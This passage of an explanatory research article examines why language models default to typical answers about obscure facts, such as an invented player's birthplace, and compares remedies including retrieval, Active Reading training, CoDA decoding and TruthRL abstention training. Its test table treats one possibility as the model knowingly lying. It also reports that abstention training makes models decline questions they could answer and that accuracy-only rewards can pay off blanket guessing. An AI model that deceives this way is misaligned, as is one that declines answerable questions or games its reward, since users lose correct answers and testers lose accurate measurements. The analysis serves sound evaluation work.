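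The recognition version would offer Alliance, Chicago and two other towns about as well known as Alliance. The invented player again provides the baseline, since a model might pick Alliance for reasons unrelated to Kowalczyk. The tester would also shuffle and reword the options, as Artificial Analysis already does in its Decision Index. That set of tests also includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline.

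Finally, the tester would repeat the open question with an invitation to abstain and a stated penalty. The three explanations should then produce different results for Kowalczyk:

| | Guess | Recall failure | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | "Chicago" | "Chicago" | "Chicago" |
| Repeated neutral questions | "Alliance" no more often than for an invented player | Mostly "Chicago", with some "Alliance" | Mostly "Alliance" |
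| Choice of four towns | "Alliance" no more often than for an invented player | "Alliance" clearly more often | "Alliance" nearly always |
| Invitation to abstain | Declines, if it is honest about its certainty | Declines, or recalls "Alliance" with effort | "Alliance" |

Giving a model the option to abstain shows whether its guess or recall failure also misrepresents its certainty. If the model abstains when told to answer only if it is at least 50% confident, its earlier answer of "Chicago" was only following the format. If it still answers "Chicago" but its sampled answers are spread across a dozen cities, it is claiming more certainty than it has. If nearly all its samples are "Chicago", it is overconfident, which is a calibration error rather than dishonesty.

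Testers will still have trouble telling a guess from a recall failure. A trace of the fact can be too weak to appear in hundreds of samples, and a model can sometimes pick the right town by ruling out the others. Results for a single player would also prove little, so a tester would compare rates over many pairs. Lies are easier to identify, because the model must give the right answer reliably in one setting and a different answer in another. Even then, the tester should try several neutral wordings of the original request, in case the model recalled the fact in one setting and missed it in the other.

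## Which remedies bring back the rare fact, and which only reduce wrong answers?

A remedy for false answers about Kowalczyk can get the model to answer "Alliance", or just stop it from answering "Chicago". Both reduce wrong answers, but only the first recovers the fact.

### Looking the fact up

In retrieval, a search program (the retriever) finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on its weights. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can help in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, using 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B got 7% of them right from its weights and 66% with the relevant pages in its prompt. A version with 70 billion parameters got 91% with the pages.

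Lin and colleagues supplied the right pages themselves. In practice, a retriever has to find them, and retrievers have trouble with rare subjects too. Many are "dense", meaning they use embedding models to find passages close in meaning to the question. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) notes that dense retrievers do far worse than BM25, an older method that matches exact words, on simple questions about named people and things. One reason, according to *RPDR* (2026), is that a dense retriever mainly matches the common part of a rare name, such as "John". A search for an obscure John could then return a page about a famous one, and the model would answer from the wrong biography.

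Retrievers also rank passages partly by features unrelated to the facts. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes a bias toward passages that mention the subject early. One of its examples is a page about the Korean name Won-yong, which lists the engineering professor Wonyong Sung among several namesakes. A retriever with this bias scores the page lower if Sung is listed last. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) tests eight retrievers for a bias toward passages that contain the expected answer. If the expected answer for a player's birthplace is Chicago, a retriever with this bias would rank passages about Chicago higher, which could reinforce the typical answer instead of correcting it.

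Access to documents doesn't close the gap between famous and obscure subjects. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026), a system that looks up information to answer questions about pictures was right 74.3% of the time for subjects with over 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, and 41.2% for those with under 100. Among 1,200 of its failures, 26% involved subjects missing from the collection it searched. In another 12%, the system missed a page that was in the collection, and in 8% it found the right page but still gave a wrong answer. The paper attributes the gap to missing documents because a second system had a similar gap. But both systems could be equally bad at finding obscure pages, and an obscure subject is presumably also harder to recognize in a picture.

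A model can also ignore the document. The NQ-Swap test replaces the answer in a passage with a different name and checks whether the model gives the new name. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, who studied overshadowing, Llama 2 7B did so only 8.5% of the time. That model is old, and requiring an exact match probably lowered the score. The test is also harder than most searches for rare facts, because the altered passage may contradict something the model has stored. With Kowalczyk, the document would only have to override a weak default.

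According to Badhe and colleagues, searching for every question can hurt accuracy on questions the model could already answer, so some systems search only when a question seems to be about something rare. If the system treats low confidence as the sign of rarity, this should work for "Chicago" at 12%. But it would skip the search for "Russia" at 90% and so miss every exception.

### Training on more text about the fact

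The alternative is to strengthen the fact in the weights. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia pages behind their questions, and compared simple repetition with several kinds of generated text:

| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| The same pages, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
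| Active Reading | 66.3% |

In Active Reading, the model gets a page and generates ways to study it, such as self-quizzing, making a timeline or connecting a new fact to a familiar one. It then writes new training text using each method. The best version also included a hint about the kind of test to prepare for, but a version without the hint still scored 63.3%. Both scores are close to the original model's score with the pages in its prompt.

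Lin and colleagues found that Active Reading's texts contained slightly fewer of the answers than the generated questions and answers did, so coverage doesn't explain why Active Reading did better. They credit the variety of its texts instead. This fits the evidence that models often store a fact but can't retrieve it when asked an ordinary question, since a fact learned in many contexts has more cues leading to it. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) similarly suggests that generated questions may teach a model to use facts it has already stored.

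Other methods also depend on variety and quantity. *EntiGraph*, described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), lists the people and things in a small set of documents and has a model write about how they are related. Training on 455 million tokens of this text gave 80% of the improvement gained from having the documents available. *SPA* (2026) found that five generated texts per passage were too few, and tried up to 3,200.

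Teaching each fact therefore takes a lot of resources, and adding more facts can reduce recall of the others. The pages Lin and colleagues used make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When they added 4 or 16 times as many other pages, recall of the original facts dropped sharply. It recovered after they made larger changes to the weights at each step and mixed in much more ordinary text, though they don't know why the ordinary text helped.

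They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens from 6 million articles. Accuracy on the full SimpleQA rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, while accuracy on two sets of more ordinary questions rose by only 2 and 4 points. So accuracy improved most on the hard, mostly obscure facts, but by far less than when they applied the method to a small set of pages.

Some of the remaining errors may lean toward the typical answer. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, one of the less successful versions answered Geoffrey Hinton, who won it in a different year. Hinton is one of the most famous people in AI, but his name is also in the document the model studied, so this could be an error of the Chicago kind or the Tulsa kind. One example isn't enough to tell how common either kind is. Letting a model write its own study material is also risky, because if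 it writes "Chicago" in a text about Kowalczyk, training on that text will strengthen the mistake.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) changes the network's design to reduce interference. The model keeps general knowledge in one set of weights and specialized knowledge in separate banks, which it loads only for related text. The most specialized banks get fewer updates, and those updates come from similar material, so common facts have less chance to overwrite rare ones. This would probably help less with near-identical statements, such as those about Dubai and Istanbul, because they would tend to share a bank.

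Model editing directly changes the weights for a chosen fact. *AFCS* (2026) mentions two such methods, ROME for single facts and MEMIT for many at once, but notes that neither is a way to teach a model a whole collection of documents. Badhe and colleagues add that repeated edits can damage related facts. Someone also has to know the right answer before making the edit.

### Amplifying the word the model ignores

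If a fact is in the weights but loses to a default, a better way of choosing the answer might be enough. Thinking achieves some of this, as GPT-5's results on WikiProfile showed. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called CoDA, which needs no further training. Their example is the question "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?", to which a model answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. CoDA works as follows:

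1. It gets the model's probabilities for the next token of the answer, given the full question $X$.
2. It hides part of the question, such as "African", and gets the probabilities again for this shortened question $X'$.
3. It compares the two for each plausible token $y$, meaning one at least 1% as probable as the top token. The comparison is
$$\log \frac{p(y \mid X)}{p(y \mid X')}.$$
A negative value means that hiding the word made the token more probable. CoDA adds up the negative values, gives credit for tokens that are plausible only with the word visible, and uses the total to decide whether the model is neglecting the word. If not, it tries hiding another.
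4. Once it finds a neglected word, it uses the same comparison as the token's new score and picks the token with the highest one.

The earlier model of a faint memory shows why this could help. With a memory of weight 0.05, the model gives Chicago 11.4% and Alliance 5.3%, so it answers "Chicago". Hiding Kowalczyk's name leaves only the prior, with Chicago at 12% and Alliance at 0.3%. Seeing the name therefore multiplies the probability of Chicago by 0.95 and that of Alliance by about 18. Comparing these factors favors Alliance, and without noise it would do so however faint the memory.

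But the contrast removes only what the model would answer without the name. If the name also raised Tulsa from 0.4% to 10%, Tulsa's ratio would be 25 and it would be chosen over Alliance. If the model has stored nothing about a player, every ratio is close to 1 and small random differences decide the answer. These differences can replace "Chicago", which would have been right for 12% of such players.

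Zhang and colleagues give gains of 13.1%, 18.3% and 27.9% on three tests. These are percentage points, and each is the largest gain on its test:

| Test | Model | Usual method | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap (proverbs) | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowing (synthetic) | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |

MemoTrap asks for things like a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. MemoTrap and NQ-Swap both put the necessary information in the prompt, so they show that CoDA can make a model follow its instructions or use a document. The overshadowing test is more relevant to recall, although Zhang and colleagues built it to contain the problem that CoDA addresses. Even there, CoDA helped less as the common statements became more dominant and interference grew stronger.

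On the same test, Llama's accuracy fell from 20.8% to 16.4% when it sampled several answers and picked the most consistent one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this method reinforces popular answers, which is expected when the model's default answer is also the one it samples most often.

### Training the model to decline

Abstention training changes the model's fallback from "Chicago" to "I don't know". Kang and colleagues did this by relabeling unfamiliar questions. A more recent method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under this scoring the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%, the same break-even point as on AA-Omniscience.

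This rule can hide a rare fact that the model would otherwise get right. In the example of the faint memory, Alliance becomes Kowalczyk's most probable birthplace when the memory's weight reaches about 0.105, but its probability passes 50% only at a weight of about 0.5. Between those weights, the 50% rule makes the model output "I don't know", though it would answer "Alliance" if it had to give an answer.

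Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared TruthRL with a simpler approach. They trained a model only to answer correctly, then used a separate probe of its internal activity to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Their results for the mostly obscure subjects in PopQA give these shares of all questions:

| Model and method | Answered | Right | Wrong |
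|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original with probe | 36.7% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy training with probe | 36.7% | 20.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthRL | 19.7% | 14.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, original with probe | 41.2% | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, accuracy training with probe | 41.2% | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, TruthRL | 20.1% | 13.8% | 6.3% |

TruthRL produced by far the fewest wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The original Qwen2.5 must have answered at least 17.3% of the questions correctly, because it got that many right among just the answers that the probe let through. After TruthRL, it answered only 14.0% correctly. Qwen3 lost at least 6 percentage points. Across three models and three sets of questions, the original model had got an average of 84% of the questions that TruthRL models declined wrong, and the other 16% right.

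TruthRL models did not choose which questions to decline any better than a good separate filter. A filter that measured how much sampled answers differed in meaning did equally well, at 85%. Users can also adjust a filter's threshold, while how often TruthRL models decline is hard to change even by retraining. In eight of the nine combinations, changing the score for declining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points. On PopQA, Qwen2.5 even answered slightly more often when declining earned half a point (23%) than when it lost half a point (19%).

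*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) offers an explanation. This kind of training compares several responses to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Once all of them are "I don't know", they score the same, and the model gets no signal to try answering again. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in agents that search for information. It sets the reward for declining according to how often the model can answer each question, and adjusts that reward if the model declines too much or too little.

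*Abstain-R1* (2026) found that removing unanswerable questions from the training data made a model more accurate on answerable ones but almost eliminated its ability to decline. Abstention training also works less well when a surname strongly predicts a birthplace, as Wang and colleagues found with their invented people.

The accuracy training in the table raised the number of right answers, but that doesn't prove it recovered rare facts. It gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and this scoring also rewards a model for always guessing "Chicago". Only questions about players from unusual places could show whether the model is recalling the fact or guessing a typical answer.

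### Stating the confidence instead

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. The work on collapsing rewards points to a method by Damani and colleagues that scores both the answer and the stated confidence $c$:

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - (c - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$, and the average reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is never negative and grows with $p$, so the model should always give its most probable answer with honest confidence. For a memory of weight 0.2, it would say "Alliance, 20%", which TruthRL would suppress.

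The first term needs enough weight relative to the miscalibration penalty. If that penalty were doubled, answering "Chicago" with 12% confidence would score 0.12 − 2 × 0.106 = −0.09 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would score higher, at zero.

Rewarding confidence in this way keeps faint memories visible, but it doesn't make them outweigh other answers. With a memory of weight 0.05, the model would still say "Chicago, 11%". The benefit also disappears if a program later discards every answer below 50% confidence. Ni and colleagues' popularity-based correction has the same weakness, since it can push a true but rare answer below the threshold.

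### A safeguard that favors typical answers

Training harder on rare text has a side effect: Badhe and colleagues note that rare passages are the ones a model is most likely to reproduce word for word. One method for preventing such copying could make recall of rare facts worse. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair a strong model that may have memorized copyrighted books with a weaker one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the program mixes their probabilities,

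$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{weak}}(y)^{1-\beta}\; p_{\text{strong}}(y)^{\beta},$$

and makes $\beta$ as large as a budget allows. The budget limits how far the mixture may move away from the weak model, and the program can save what it doesn't use for later tokens.

The idea is that when the strong model gives a word a probability near 1 and the weak one gives it a low probability, the strong model is probably reciting. But the same thing happens when the strong model has learned a rare fact. Giving answer $a$ with probability 1 uses $\ln(1/p_{\text{weak}}(a))$ of the budget. Suppose the weak model has learned nothing about Kowalczyk and gives Chicago 12% and Alliance 0.3%. Then answering "Chicago" uses 2.1 of the budget and answering "Alliance" uses 5.8, so less typical answers use more of it.

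If the budget is too small, the mixture can make the default the most probable answer. Suppose the strong model gives Alliance 95% and Chicago 1%, and $\beta$ is one third. The mixture then makes Chicago about 2.6 times as probable as Alliance.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may inadvertently suppress rare, non-copyrighted factual information". A rare name in the question can add to the problem, because the program starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains words that the strong model expected much more than the weak one did. They note that rare names could trigger this reduction by mistake, and they average the five largest differences to make that less likely.

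Their tests can't measure how much of this happens. They had the models write biographies and measured the share of claims that web searches supported. At settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, this share was 48% to 56%, compared with 9% and 16% for the two weak models alone. But a biography can still score well if the model replaces a rare detail with a vague but true statement. He and colleagues expect a more capable weak model to reduce the loss, but in these tests, replacing a weak model of 1.8 billion parameters with one of 7 billion changed the share by no more than one percentage point.

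### What a test of a remedy should report

Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate even though it doesn't improve any decision. They recommend reporting both how many questions the model answers and how many of those answers are wrong. Badhe and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for different groups of questions, because an average can hide consistent failure in a small group.

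For drift toward the typical, the groups should be the matched typical and atypical subjects described earlier. The report should also say how many of the wrong answers about atypical subjects were the typical one. This invented example compares two remedies on equal numbers of obscure players from typical and unusual places:

| | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical subjects:** right | 72% | 55% | 82% |
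| Wrong | 28% | 5% | 4% |
| Declined | 0% | 40% | 14% |
| **Atypical subjects:** right | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong, with the typical answer | 42% | 14% | 10% |
| Wrong, with another answer | 28% | 1% | 6% |
| Declined | 0% | 65% | 24% |

Both remedies cut the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, from 49% to 10%. Remedy B doubled the number of unusual birthplaces the model got right, while Remedy A reduced it by a third. In nearly all the errors that remained under Remedy A, the model gave the typical answer.

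Even these totals can hide facts that a remedy recovered and others that it lost. Comparing each question before and after brings them out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use this breakdown:

$$\text{wrong after} = \text{wrong before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{wrong answers withheld}.$$

"Corrected" counts answers that went from wrong to right, and "broken" counts those that went from right to wrong. The equation omits right answers that the model now withholds, because losing them doesn't change the number of errors, so a tester would have to count them separately. For atypical subjects, the number of recovered facts is the number of corrected answers minus the broken answers and the withheld right answers.
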